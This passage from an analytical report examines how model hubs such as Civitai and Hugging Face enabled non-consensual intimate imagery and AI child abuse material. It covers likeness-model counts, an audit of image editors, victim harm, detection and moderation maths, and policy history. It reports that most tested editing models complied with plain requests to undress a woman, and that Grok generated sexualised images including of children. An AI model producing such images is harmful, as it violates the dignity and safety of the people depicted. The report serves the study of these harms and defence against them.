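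On the anonymous forum, 23% of requests received a response, whereas 84% of Civitai's bounties ended in an award. The comparison is rough, because the forum requests were for abusive images and the bounties were for all kinds of things, including logos and dragons. Even so, it suggests that an organised market can do much to help people get what they ask for. The forum was not independent of the hubs, since *From Celebrities to Anyone* found that fine-tuned open models had made the abusive images easier to produce.

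A LoRA can also be reused after the request it was made for has been met. Someone who pays $6 for a picture of a dragon gets one picture, but if they pay $6 for a dragon LoRA and the maker publishes it, thousands of people can find it, including many who would never have thought to ask for one. One person's request can therefore lead to new use by others, even if the hub never promotes the file.

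The rising share of adult images is harder to interpret. Rewards may have changed what existing users made, but the mix of users may also have changed, as people who wanted adult content came to Civitai because other services didn't allow it and other users left. Wei and colleagues scored prompts for explicitness from 0 to 1 and found an average of 0.286 on Civitai and 0.007 on Midjourney. That gap could come from differences in the sites' users, their rules or the habits people learned on each site.

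Hubs probably did not create the desire for sexual images, but they likely increased both the supply and the number of people who used it. To separate the effect of rewards from that of storage, researchers would need a hub to change only one of them. Civitai did this in April 2025, when it cut off earnings from content showing real people but kept hosting it. The following month it removed the likeness models, so researchers had only a few weeks to observe the effect.

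## Documented abuse: sexual images of real people and of children

Researchers can directly test what a likeness model, such as those Civitai removed in May 2025, can draw. They can sometimes infer what its maker wanted people to draw with it from its name, tags and description. They seldom see what people actually draw, because people can run these models on their own computers.

### Consent in five hard cases

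The difference between acceptable and abusive likeness models is whether the person shown agreed, which is harder to settle in some cases than in others. The ability to make sexual pictures doesn't separate them, because people can use almost any adapter for a face that way. Nor does the fact that the pictures are fake. Qiwei, Santo and colleagues (2026), in *AI/ML Deepfake Research is Misaligned with AI-Generated Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery*, point out that consent and authenticity are separate matters, since a genuine photograph can be NCII and an artist who generates a nude self-portrait harms nobody.

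An adult performer might commission a model of their own likeness and sell access to it. The model would have a sexual purpose, but its pictures would not be NCII as long as buyers kept to the agreed terms. A performer who agrees to appear in a film has not thereby agreed to such a model. Hawkins and colleagues report that 14 of the 100 most downloaded celebrity models on Civitai depicted people who work in adult entertainment. They found no suggestion of consent in any of the roughly 2,000 likeness models they examined closely.

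A hub can't tell from the file whether a model described as a self-portrait really depicts the uploader, because an adapter trained on the uploader's own photographs looks no different from one trained on a former partner's. The same doubt applies to the few Civitai bounties whose requesters claimed to be the person shown or a spouse, and a spouse can't consent on someone else's behalf. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that hubs demand evidence of consent before they host a model. That evidence would have to show who the person was and which uses they had agreed to.

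A cartoonist might use a model trained to depict a head of state to draw that politician steering a paper boat. The politician hasn't consented, but democracies generally let people mock their leaders, and the picture isn't intimate. But anyone who downloads the same model could use it to make a sexual picture of the politician. A picture can also be intimate without nudity. Qiwei and colleagues note that some recent NCII consists of pictures from which someone has tried to remove a woman's hijab.

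There is little reason to allow a likeness model of a private person without their consent. Nobody needs one for commentary on public life, and the person may never learn that it exists. Wagner and Cetinic add that many of the YouTubers and Instagram users whom Civitai's creators treated as celebrities may lack the money to get such images removed from the internet.

The last case is a composite face, made by blending photographs of several adults. If the result resembles none of them, a sexual picture made with the model isn't NCII, because it depicts no identifiable person. But if one person's features dominate, their friends may recognise them, even if the maker didn't intend it. Using a composite face does not solve the problem for sexual images of children. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, explain that makers may have trained a model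 on images of real abuse. If so, its pictures exploit real children even when the face belongs to nobody.

### Almost 35,000 likeness models

Hawkins and colleagues first collected Civitai's records for every model whose creator had tagged it as depicting a celebrity. In an initial check, they found that these models were almost always meant to produce photorealistic pictures of a named person. By the end of 2024, Civitai had 34,439 such models, which had been downloaded 14,908,183 times, an average of about 430 each. Creators uploaded almost 2,400 of them in December 2024.

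Making a likeness model takes only a few photographs, a home computer and less than an hour, so almost anyone who appears online could be a subject. One of the supposed celebrities had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Even so, a small group uploaded many of the models. About half of the 2,804 accounts had uploaded only one model, while a single account had uploaded 975.

The widely quoted figure that 96% of the targets were women comes from a different sample. The researchers searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with "Stable Diffusion" or "Flux" in their names, discarded those with few downloads, and read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349. The Civitai part of the sample includes only LoRA adapters. The researchers labelled 2,081 models as likeness models, of which 2,006 depicted women, 74 depicted men and one depicted a non-binary person. (The paper gives totals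 of 2,083 and 2,008, which don't match its rows, but the percentage is the same.)

The broader collection gave a similar result. Of the 100 most downloaded celebrity models, 97 depicted women, one a man and two mixed groups. In the hand-labelled sample, models of women accounted for 98% of downloads on Civitai. The researchers judged gender from names, which may have caused a few errors, but not enough to explain a gap this wide.

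Likeness models made up 29% of the Flux models and 7% of the Stable Diffusion ones. Among Flux adapters uploaded to Civitai, the share rose to 44% in December 2024. Uploads of celebrity models had jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux. Hawkins and colleagues think Flux's better pictures and cheaper customisation encouraged people to make more celebrity models. The timing fits that explanation, though Civitai was growing quickly anyway.

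### Signs of sexual purpose

Almost all the sexual tags counted earlier only advertised sex appeal. They appeared on about 14.5% of the celebrity models, while well under 1% had an explicit tag. Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people, which gave creators good reason to avoid explicit tags. The site had no equivalent rule against the models themselves, so a creator could upload one with modest example pictures, and the people who downloaded it could use it to make sexual ones.

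One creator's description said that training on sexual pictures had biased the model toward sexual results. Other creators asked people not to make or publish sexual pictures but did nothing to prevent it. In the hand-labelled sample, 257 of the 2,081 likeness models also counted as sexual, mostly because the person named in the title worked in adult entertainment.

This is good evidence that some creators wanted people to make NCII. It doesn't establish what proportion did, since a flattering tag may describe a portrait model, and a model with no suggestive tags may have been made for abuse. Hawkins and colleagues generated no pictures, for ethical reasons, so they inferred each model's purpose only from its name, tags and description.

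### From 33,804 adapters to 8,243 people

Wagner and Cetinic instead counted adapters that were flagged in Civitai's records as models of a "person of interest". They found 33,804, or 15% of all the adapters on the site in January 2025. Hawkins and colleagues' count of 34,439 is close, but it includes every type of model whose creator had chosen the celebrity tag. Many files must appear in both counts, so the two can't be added together to get a total.

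To find out who the adapters depicted, the researchers extracted personal names from the file names and used three language models to identify each person. They kept an answer only if at least two models gave the same name and country and all three gave the same gender. They then dropped fictional characters and adapters trained on several people, and grouped all the adapters of the same individual. This left 8,243 people.

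Actors were the largest group among both women and men, followed by adult performers among the women and public figures among the men. The United States, the United Kingdom and Japan were the most common countries, and the Japanese group included many voice actors.

The adapters probably depict more than 8,243 people, because the researchers discarded every uncertain case. Language models can identify only people with a public record, so private individuals were the most likely to be excluded. The breakdown by profession therefore covers recognisable targets and doesn't show how many adapters depicted a classmate, a colleague or a former partner.

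### Why downloads don't count images or victims

The number of sexual images made with these files could be far lower or far higher than the 15 million downloads. Some downloads may be the same person downloading a file twice, and some files may never be opened. One user may make a dozen images while another makes thousands. People can also get a file from a friend or use it on the hub's own generator, neither of which adds to the download count.

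It is also unclear how many of the pictures made with likeness models are sexual, since some people will have used the models for fan art or jokes. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that nobody can count non-consensual intimate images (NCII) from the hubs' records, and that other figures are unlikely to become available because people generate the pictures on their own machines.

Download counts also don't measure how many people are victims or how much each one suffers. Dozens of models with a million downloads between them may all depict one famous actor. A student may suffer more than that actor from a model that only three people have downloaded, if those three are classmates.

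### What people asked Hugging Face's image editors to do

Researchers can measure something closer to actual use with image editors, because people send their requests to a website. On Hugging Face, anyone can publish a "Space", a small web page that runs a model for visitors, usually for free. Researchers at AI Forensics, an organisation that investigates online platforms, audited these pages in summer 2026. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) focus on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) in *Unmoderated by Design*, and make clear that they do not object to sexual images that adults make consensually.

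The researchers first collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 for each, and had a language model read the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% contained any check on the finished output, and none screened the user's text or pictures. A Space without such a filter could still be fairly safe if its model refused, so the researchers also tested the models behind the leading image-editing Spaces. Seven of the nine models complied when given a picture of a woman who does not exist and a single plain request to undress her.

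This test shows what the models can do. It can't reliably show how often they comply with such requests, because it involved only nine models and one request. The two models that didn't comply might have complied with different wording. But most of the leading editors did comply, even though the researchers used no tricks.

For the last part of the audit, Bouchaud and Semenzin published image-editing Spaces of their own, without advertising them as sexual, and recorded what visitors asked for. Every visitor got an error message instead of a picture. After a week, the researchers had 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. They used a language model to classify these and checked a portion by hand. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the web page that summarises the audit, doesn't make clear which total the figure for minors refers to, but the full report does:

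| Type of request | Share reported | Approximate number | Share of all 1,081 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 | 73% |
| To undress or sexualise someone in the uploaded picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 | 61% |
| Targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 | 4.9% |
| Depicting a recognisable person | 3.6% of all requests | 39 | 3.6% |

Women made up 95% of the people whom users tried to undress or sexualise. Very few of the people pictured were recognisable, which suggests that a study of celebrity models can miss many of the people at risk. But the researchers couldn't tell how many of the unrecognised people were real. Some pictures may have shown invented people, and a few users may have uploaded pictures of themselves.

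Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73% a lower bound, because Spaces that advertise sexual content presumably attract more of it. The bound is reasonable for those Spaces, but not for image editing on Hugging Face as a whole. The figure comes from a few new pages over one week. The researchers recorded no accounts or addresses, to protect privacy, so they can't rule out that a handful of users sent many of the requests. The error message may also have led people to reword their requests, and each new version would have counted separately.

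Despite these weaknesses, the experiment is the most direct evidence of what people try to do on a hub. None of the requests needed a likeness model. The researchers later built a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce NCII, and they report that it found such Spaces on the site.

### AI-made images of child abuse

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, has legal permission to search for and assess child abuse imagery. Its analysts can therefore examine the images themselves, which the researchers who count models cannot do. In 2025 the analysts identified 8,029 AI-generated images and videos showing realistic child sexual abuse, according to the foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026).

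The total was 14% higher than the year before, the charity announced in *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443, so if the totals for the two years are comparable, the number of still images must have fallen by about a third. The number of images then rose again. Analysts found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). Some showed children under two, the Internet Watch Foundation reports in *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found*.

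The number of reports is another measure, since one report may lead to one picture or hundreds. The charity received 491 reports containing realistic AI CSAM in 2025, up from 193 in 2024, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The number of images and videos rose by 14% in the same year. These figures depend on where analysts look and what the public reports, so they are better evidence that the problem is growing than of how fast.

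These counts are also likely to be too low. Analysts record an item as AI-generated only if its source or metadata indicates this. Older AI images had a recognisable airbrushed look, but newer ones resemble amateur photographs, and analysts sometimes recognise an image as synthetic only because they know the victim and know that the scene never happened. People also share files over encrypted networks that the charity can't observe. AI material is still a small part of all the abuse imagery the charity finds.

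The AI videos tend to show more severe abuse than other videos. Under UK sentencing guidelines, the most serious of three categories covers penetrative sexual activity, sadism and sexual activity with an animal. Analysts placed 65% of the AI videos from 2025 in this category, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos they assessed. Someone using AI can depict an act without filming it, which may explain much of the difference. The two groups of videos may also come from different sources, so the comparison isn't controlled. Girls appeared in 97% of the AI images for which analysts recorded the child's sex.

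### What fine-tuned models do to known victims

Fine-tuning contributes directly to this abuse. In December 2025, the charity's analysts found 202 models that users had shared on one dark web forum. Some reproduced the likenesses of identified victims of past abuse, and others those of child actors, influencers and young athletes. An earlier investigation found one offender, whom analysts believe is still active, sharing links to models of 128 victims.

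The charity describes a woman, now in her twenties, whom it calls Olivia. Someone she trusted abused her between the ages of three and eight, and pictures of the abuse have circulated for years. Offenders have since trained adapters on those pictures and shared the files for free, so strangers can make new images of her as a child.

Old photographs can be matched against databases of known abuse images, but an adapter can produce any number of new pictures that no database contains. Removing the original photographs from the internet does not stop the adapter from producing more.

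Offenders also have practical reasons to prefer models they can download. Some of the dark web forums that the charity monitors ban members who try to make abuse images with cloud services, because a company could identify them. In January 2026, though, one user posted 16 images and claimed to have made them with Grok. Analysts judged three of these illegal but couldn't verify where they came from. The charity says these offenders still generally prefer models that run offline.

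However, the charity reports that some offenders no longer need adapters because newer models can work from a single picture of a child. The count of 202 models on the forum therefore can't measure how many children are at risk, and it also leaves out models that offenders share privately.

### What victims suffer

Knowing that an image is fake does little to help the person in it. Qiwei and colleagues distinguish harm to viewers, who may believe something false, from harm to the subject, who has lost control over how others see them. The subject is harmed even if no one is fooled, and forums that publish this material often already label it as fake.

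Research on safeguards has mostly focused on deception. Qiwei and colleagues selected 39 of the most cited technical papers from 2020 to 2025 on defending against deepfakes. Five mentioned non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) in passing, the other 34 did not mention it, and none designed a defence specifically against it. Labelling a picture as synthetic may help a voter avoid being deceived, but it won't stop a student's classmates from looking at a sexual picture of her.

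A 14-year-old girl whose classmates had used an undressing app on her photograph said the fake image carried "the same shame and the same guilt as a real photo". The Internet Watch Foundation quotes her and cites research by the Children's Commissioner for England, who found that girls were reducing their presence online to protect themselves. Ding and colleagues report that adult women do the same, and that victims suffer psychological, physical, financial and reputational harm. They also cite a 2024 investigation that found tens of thousands of items of fake sexual content depicting 26 members of the US Congress, 25 of them women.

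According to Wagner and Cetinic, the consequences for victims range from a minor nuisance to suicide or murder, depending partly on the culture they live in. Researchers can't yet say how common each outcome is for these images. Much of the evidence comes from individual accounts, surveys of what people think or fear, and older work on real photographs.

There is more research on survivors of child abuse whose photographs have circulated. In a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which the Internet Watch Foundation cites, nearly 70% of survivors constantly feared that someone who had seen the images would recognise them, and 30% had already been recognised in this way. The survey predates modern image generators, and survivors who answered may differ from those who didn't. But AI gives these survivors more reason to fear being recognised, since people can now keep making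 new images of them. Megan, another survivor, worried that altered images would make it look as though she had enjoyed the abuse.

Ó Ciardha and colleagues write that it isn't yet clear whether AI CSAM causes its own pattern of trauma. But they consider it almost certain that the known effects of circulating abuse images, including post-traumatic stress, anxiety and self-blame, persist when someone alters or multiplies those images. They add that survivors' memories of the abuse may become distorted.

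Other children become victims without any earlier abuse when extortionists turn an ordinary photograph into a sexual one and threaten to send it to the child's family or friends. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite an analysis of reports of financial sexual extortion, which found that 11% of the reports with identifiable tactics involved fabricated sexual images. Victims of sexual extortion in general commonly suffer shame, anxiety and suicidal thoughts, and researchers have linked such extortion to a number of suicides.

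In the first half of 2026, a British service that helps under-18s remove sexual images of themselves received 420 reports of images that the children believed were faked, more than the 397 it received in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these images may have been made with ordinary photo-editing software, and the rise may partly reflect greater awareness of the service.

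AI images can also harm children who appear in none of them, by making investigations harder. Police have to work out whether a picture shows a real child in danger, and every realistic synthetic picture adds to that work. Offenders have also discussed using AI to change faces and backgrounds in genuine abuse images, which would make the child harder to find.

### Whether synthetic abuse images are a harmless substitute

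Some people have argued that synthetic images could reduce abuse, by giving those with a sexual interest in children an outlet that involves no real child. Ó Ciardha and colleagues trace the philosophical version of this argument to Ole Martin Moen and Aksel Sterri, who wrote before modern image generators existed. The argument assumes that making the images harms nobody and that having them makes some people less likely to offend.

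The first claim is false for much of what the Internet Watch Foundation describes. An adapter made to generate images of Olivia exploits her, and an undressed picture of a classmate exploits that classmate, whether or not anyone's behaviour changes. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (2024) treats images of child sexual abuse as a separate category because societies tend to regard making them as harmful in itself, even if nobody else sees them.

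The evidence that viewing abuse images leads people to seek contact with children is less settled. The Internet Watch Foundation cites a survey by the Finnish organisation Protect Children in which 44% of 5,171 respondents said that viewing abuse images had made them think about seeking contact with a child, and 37% said they had sought such contact after viewing. But the respondents were dark web users who chose to take part, and the survey was not about AI images. People already inclined to seek contact may also view more abuse images, so the figures don't prove that viewing caused the behaviour.

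Some national studies have found fewer sexual offences where pornography, including abuse images, became easier to obtain. Ó Ciardha and colleagues consider these findings hard to interpret because many other things changed at the same time. They also reject the comparison between generating abuse images and supplying drugs to addicts under supervision, because anyone with a downloaded model uses it without supervision or limits, often within a community that encourages further offending.

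They leave open the narrow possibility that some people might benefit from carefully controlled synthetic material that neither depicts real children nor derives from images of them. That would be a question for clinicians to research. The models circulating on dark web forums would not meet those conditions, and no good evidence shows that these models prevent abuse.

### What can be traced to the hubs

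Ding and colleagues identify 11 kinds of technology that contribute to AI-made NCII, including training datasets, undressing apps, search engines, app stores and payment processors. Hubs fall under the kind they call developer platforms. An abusive image may depend on several of these technologies, so a hub can contribute to the harm without being its only cause.

The likeness model itself is the clearest harm that can be traced to a hub. Civitai and Hugging Face hosted files that let strangers depict identifiable people, with no sign that those people had agreed. Qiwei and colleagues regard this loss of control over one's likeness as a harm to dignity, and on that view the harm doesn't depend on how many pictures anyone made. The hubs' records show that people downloaded the celebrity models almost 15 million times.

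It is much harder to trace a particular sexual image to the model that made it. Picture files sometimes contain metadata that lists the checkpoint and adapters used, but anyone can delete it. Without it, a victim who finds a picture of herself usually can't tell whether it came from an adapter on Civitai, an editor on Hugging Face, a closed service or an app. The earlier study of an anonymous forum supports a general link between fine-tuned open models and abusive images, but it can't be used to trace each picture to a hub.

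Hugging Face is more closely linked to hosted Spaces, because it provides the computers that run them. The requests that Bouchaud and Semenzin recorded show what people tried to do there, but not how many abusive pictures other Spaces produced. Only Hugging Face or the people who run those Spaces could have that information.

The connection to mainstream hubs is weakest for AI CSAM. The 202 models were on a dark web forum, and the Internet Watch Foundation does not report that any came from a mainstream hub. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on Civitai for making photorealistic pictures of minors. Offenders may have obtained base models, training software or instructions from ordinary websites, but the published counts don't record whether they did.

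Other abuse did not require a hub. Grok's users needed no adapter to make sexualised pictures, and Qiwei and colleagues cite an estimate that it produced more than 3 million of them around New Year 2026, including at least 23,000 of children. Many children who make sexual pictures of classmates use undressing apps. Some of these apps run on openly published code, so an open model may be involved even when the child has never heard of a hub.

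## How hubs moderate models, and what happens after a ban

A moderator can usually tell whether a picture breaks a site's rules by looking at it, but has to judge a model by pictures that nobody has made yet. An adapter for someone's face may produce a portrait or a sexual image, depending on what another user later types on a computer the hub can't monitor.

Gorwa and Veale argue that models are harder to govern than posts because a model is both content and a tool. Some models contain content in the sense that they can reproduce pictures memorised in training. As a tool, a model has many uses, including harmful ones its maker never intended. Moderators of ordinary posts mostly weigh free expression against public safety. Gorwa and Veale consider that too narrow for models, since one model connected to an automated account could spread abusive images across the internet. They compare the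 problem to the one GitHub faced when it had to write rules for hacking tools with both legitimate and criminal uses.

### What a hub can inspect

| What the hub checks | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Names, tags and descriptions | What the uploader says the model depicts | Anything the uploader leaves out |
| Example images | Prohibited pictures on the model's own page | Everything else the model can draw |
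| Training metadata | The labels on some training pictures, with counts | Files without captions, and anything the labels don't mention |
| File hashes | Exact copies of a file that moderators have already banned | New models and altered copies |
| Test outputs | What the model draws in response to chosen prompts | Abilities those prompts don't bring out |

The first two checks take few resources, and hubs have relied on them heavily. Until May 2025, Civitai banned sexual images of real people but allowed models that reproduced a real person's likeness, as long as the example images were modest. Its child-safety checks had a similar gap. Civitai told Thorn that it used its own software and a contractor's to look for signs of minors in each model's title, description and images. It did not test what new uploads could generate.

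Moderation tools can also rate the same images differently. Ghosh and colleagues compared Civitai's ratings of the example images in its bounties with the results of OpenAI's moderation tool. The results matched on whether a bounty was safe for work in 77% of cases. This rose to 84% when the researchers counted R-rated images as safe, so part of the difference came from the companies' different thresholds for what is safe.

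Metadata can reveal details about training pictures that a model's page doesn't show, but only a third of the adapters in Wagner and Cetinic's sample had readable captions. User reports can fill some of the gaps. Civitai received 11,048 reports about models between April 2024, when it joined Thorn's child-safety programme, and January 2025. Anyone who reported a model had to show that it had produced the offending picture. Few victims could do this because they usually see only the picture.

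Once a moderator has confirmed that a model breaks the rules, hashes make the ban easier to enforce. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file's contents, and identical files have identical hashes. Civitai adds the hashes of banned models to a blocklist, rejects new uploads that match and searches its collection daily for other copies. Thorn keeps a separate list of models it has verified as optimised for making AI CSAM. Invoke, a company that makes image-generation software, uses that list to block those models.

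### Testing what a model can draw

A hub could learn much more by running each model. Civitai told Thorn that it had looked into doing this on dedicated computers, using fixed prompts and classifiers to check the results. It said it didn't have enough hardware to test everything but expected to launch a trial system in 2025.

AI Forensics built a prototype for a narrower task, testing the image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face. Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026), in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, explain that the test has to establish both that the result is sexual and that it still shows the person in the original photograph. In simplified form, a Space fails if it turns photograph x into a picture x′ for which

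n(x′) ≥ τ_n  and  sim(x, x′) ≥ τ_f

Here n is a classifier's score for sexual content, sim measures how similar the two faces are, and τ_n and τ_f are thresholds that the tester picks. Testing whether an editor could put a particular dog in a hat would require the same two kinds of check, one for the hat and one for whether it is still the same dog.

In August 2026 the prototype found several Spaces that could undress a person in a photograph. Bouchaud and Faddoul don't give its error rates, and they acknowledge that the threshold for a matching face is arbitrary. A nudity detector also misses pictures that sexualise someone who is still dressed. The test can't detect an editor that draws a celebrity from a name alone, because there is no original photograph to compare. A tool that recognises celebrities could help. This last gap may matter less than it seems, since 96% of the requests for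 NCII in AI Forensics' earlier experiment involved people who weren't public figures.

Bouchaud and Faddoul report that 83% of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces use the same framework, Gradio, which lets other software send them requests automatically. They were answering the argument that Hugging Face couldn't moderate Spaces because each runs whatever code its maker wrote. The figure is good evidence that testing Spaces at scale is possible, but it doesn't show that Hugging Face could filter every request visitors make. The company would also have to repeat the tests, because a Space can change after it passes.

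Testing adapters would be harder because the hub would first need a suitable checkpoint and the right trigger words for each adapter. Testing for AI CSAM also faces a legal obstacle, because a successful test would produce an illegal image.

### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose a hub has 230,000 models, about as many as Civitai had in January 2025. Assume that its detector catches 90% of the models that break a rule and wrongly flags 5% of those that don't. The share of flagged models that really break the rule, called precision, is

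precision = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

where s is the share of violations the detector catches, f is the share of acceptable models it wrongly flags, and π is the share of all models that break the rule.

| | 15% break the rule | 0.1% break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Models that break the rule | 34,500 | 230 |
| Caught | 31,050 | 207 |
| Missed | 3,450 | 23 |
| Acceptable models flagged | 9,775 | 11,489 |
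| Precision | 76% | 1.8% |

The first column resembles a ban on likeness models, which made up about 15% of Civitai's adapters. The second is closer to a search for models that can produce AI CSAM. Civitai had removed 198 of those models by January 2025, slightly under 0.1% of its collection. It found them mainly through user reports and may have missed many more.

In the first case, a hub that automatically deleted every flagged model would be right about three times in four. In the second, it would delete about 55 acceptable models for every one that broke the rule. If a person instead spent ten minutes checking each flagged model, the work would take about 1,950 hours, or roughly a year for one employee. That is a modest amount of work to find 207 models that broke the rule. Checking new uploads would take even less. Civitai's collection grew by about 370 models a day during 2024, and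 at that rate the same detector would flag about 19 a day.

A second test on the flagged models would help too. With the same error rates, it would keep 186 of the 207 real violations and 574 of the false alarms, raising precision to about 24%. This assumes the two tests make unrelated mistakes, but both might misclassify the same youthful-looking cartoon characters.

Hugging Face's *ncii-guard-v02* gives some idea of the error rates a classifier can achieve. The model, which appears to come from the company's society and ethics team, flags requests for NCII sent to image editors. In a test on 980 requests, 70 of which were for NCII, it caught 60 of the 70 and wrongly flagged 9 others at the usual threshold of 0.5, giving a precision of 87%. With the same error rates, precision would exceed 99% on pages like the ones AI Forensics ran, where about three in five requests were to sexualise someone.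 It would be about 8% on a service where one request in a thousand was.

People who want NCII also have a reason to disguise their requests. The classifier caught 86% of plain requests, but a median of 73% across 35 kinds of disguise. The classifier works only in English, and its documentation recommends using it to support human review, not to block requests automatically. The documentation for an earlier version, Hugging Face's *ncii-light-guard-v01*, warns that its labels don't prove intent or lack of consent, and that its results differed noticeably by gender.

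Base rates also make some published figures hard to interpret. Civitai told Thorn that the detectors checking its generator's output for minors and sexual content were 75 to 80% accurate. It also reported catching 252,511 prompts for what seemed to be AI CSAM, or 0.027% of all requests. If violations are that rare, a detector that never flagged anything would be more than 99.9% accurate. Civitai presumably measured accuracy on a test set with many more violations, but readers can't tell from a single accuracy figure how many abusive images the detectors missed or how many harmless ones they flagged.

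### Civitai's rules from 2023 to 2026

Civitai's first major controls applied to its image generator. In December 2023, 404 Media reported that executives at OctoML, the contractor that ran the generator, had said some of the images it produced might count as child pornography. Civitai introduced two controls the same day, according to 404 Media. One blocked prompts that combined celebrities' names with sexual terms, though the reporters found that it missed some celebrities. The other was an embedding, a learned word like those used in textual inversion, which the site added to any prompt with a mature theme to steer the model away from drawing children. OctoML still stopped working with Civitai, which said within days that it had found a possible replacement. Neither control affected people who downloaded a model and ran it on their own computers.

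In April 2024 Civitai agreed to a set of child-safety principles that Thorn had drawn up with the non-profit All Tech Is Human. Thorn's third progress report, which covers the period to January 2025, found that seven of the nine commitments applied to the site. Civitai had met two of them and made some progress on three. It had not started the other two, which were marking generated pictures as AI-made and asking uploaders what they had done to keep their models from being used against children. These findings rely on Civitai's own account, which Thorn did not audit.

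Civitai removed 198 models as capable of producing AI CSAM, and 15 of them returned after changes meant to prevent them from producing it. Thorn also lists 183 models "optimized" for such images. These are probably the removed models that did not return, since 198 minus 15 is 183. Civitai let users run some other models on its own generator but not download them. It had also fitted one series of models on the generator with small add-ons that suppress a concept. The downloadable versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its many descendants did not yet have this protection.

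Between 17 and 22 August 2024, the site banned bounties for models or images of real people. Some earlier bounties had carried a notice allowing only work-safe, non-commercial pictures and inviting the person shown to request removal. Ghosh and colleagues found this notice on 85.6% of the 299 non-explicit bounties for real people but on only 58.3% of the 24 explicit ones. Even with so few explicit bounties, a gap that wide is unlikely to be chance. The 14 explicit bounties with the notice stayed up even though it prohibited explicit images. Some bounties for real people were still online when the researchers wrote their paper, long after the ban.

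In April 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes, as 404 Media reported. It also restricted likeness models but kept hosting them. Its card processor found these changes insufficient and cut Civitai off in May. From 23 May, users could no longer buy Buzz or start memberships by card, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

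That week Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person. It called the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners", according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, and cited new laws in the United States and Europe. The new rule closed the gap in the old one by banning likeness models even if their example images were modest. Civitai gave uploaders a short period to retrieve their files before it deleted them.

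Two months later, the model developer Stability AI changed its terms to prohibit sexually explicit images. Civitai responded by withdrawing Stability AI's core models from its generator, according to Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025).

Civitai then began to divide its site. Civitai Green, its safe-for-work site, started as a filtered view of the main site and later became independent. Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative* dates the final split to April 2026, when the adult community moved to a separate address. Sogni competes with Civitai and has an interest in emphasising the disruption, so its date and description are less certain than Civitai's own account of the earlier step. Civitai was still adding models to its generator and expanding its training tools in November 2026, according to Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026).

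### Tensor.Art and Hugging Face

Tensor.Art came under the same pressure from payment companies. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that the site announced it was "temporarily" restricting models and posts that were pornographic or depicted celebrities. Civitai, by contrast, had removed depictions of real people but kept most lawful adult material.

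Many of the files that Civitai rejected ended up on Hugging Face, which never announced a decision to host them. Civitai users had begun copying likeness models in early May 2025, before the ban. In July, 404 Media found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, out of at least 50,000 that Civitai had deleted. Their new pages had generic titles that didn't identify the people depicted. Hugging Face's content policy prohibited sexual content created without explicit consent but had no explicit rule against models of real people.

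Some of the files plainly broke the existing policy. A week after 404 Media's report, *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, identified dozens of models whose names showed they were for making sexual images of celebrities. Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of links. Hugging Face removed some of the models but left others, and it didn't ban the accounts that had uploaded them. A spokesperson said that the company was always working to identify such content and encouraged people to report it. Transformer soon found more models from the same accounts.

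Transformer's 2026 follow-up, *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, reported that Hugging Face had removed some of the earlier models, but many others remained, and most of the accounts still existed. One user was hosting more than a dozen adapters for making nude images of people in or near politics, including sitting members of Congress. Hugging Face did not comment before publication.

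Deleting only the files that journalists list is a slow way to enforce a policy. A few accounts had uploaded much of the archive, so reviewing all their uploads would probably have removed a large share of it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, describes a similar pattern with text models. Hugging Face removed one that was marketed for cyberattacks, but many others without safety training stayed up. Stokel-Walker also reports Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, which gives the hub a much richer owner and makes a lack of resources a weaker excuse.

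AI Forensics' July 2026 audit of the image-editing Spaces led France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, to refer the matter to the European Commission, the French media regulator and the police service that handles reports of illegal content, according to Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*.

Two days after the audit, Senator Margaret Hassan wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue. In the letter, released by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), she asked how the company reviewed Spaces before they became public, how many it had found that could make NCII, how many it had removed and how a victim can report a tool. She cited press reports that Hugging Face had acknowledged a "gap" in how developers adopt safeguards but had said it wasn't technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the platform.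 She asked whether the company had ever tried. Hassan requested answers by 20 August 2026, and no reply appears to be public.

Hugging Face's claim may be true of a single filter for every Space, since each Space runs its own code. But the company could require makers of image editors to include a filter, or it could run tests like AI Forensics' and suspend Spaces that fail.

### Whether a ban reduces access

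The 5,000 models on Hugging Face were about a tenth of those Civitai had deleted. This is a minimum, because people were still uploading files when 404 Media counted them, and there may have been copies elsewhere. A count of files also doesn't show how much people still used the models.

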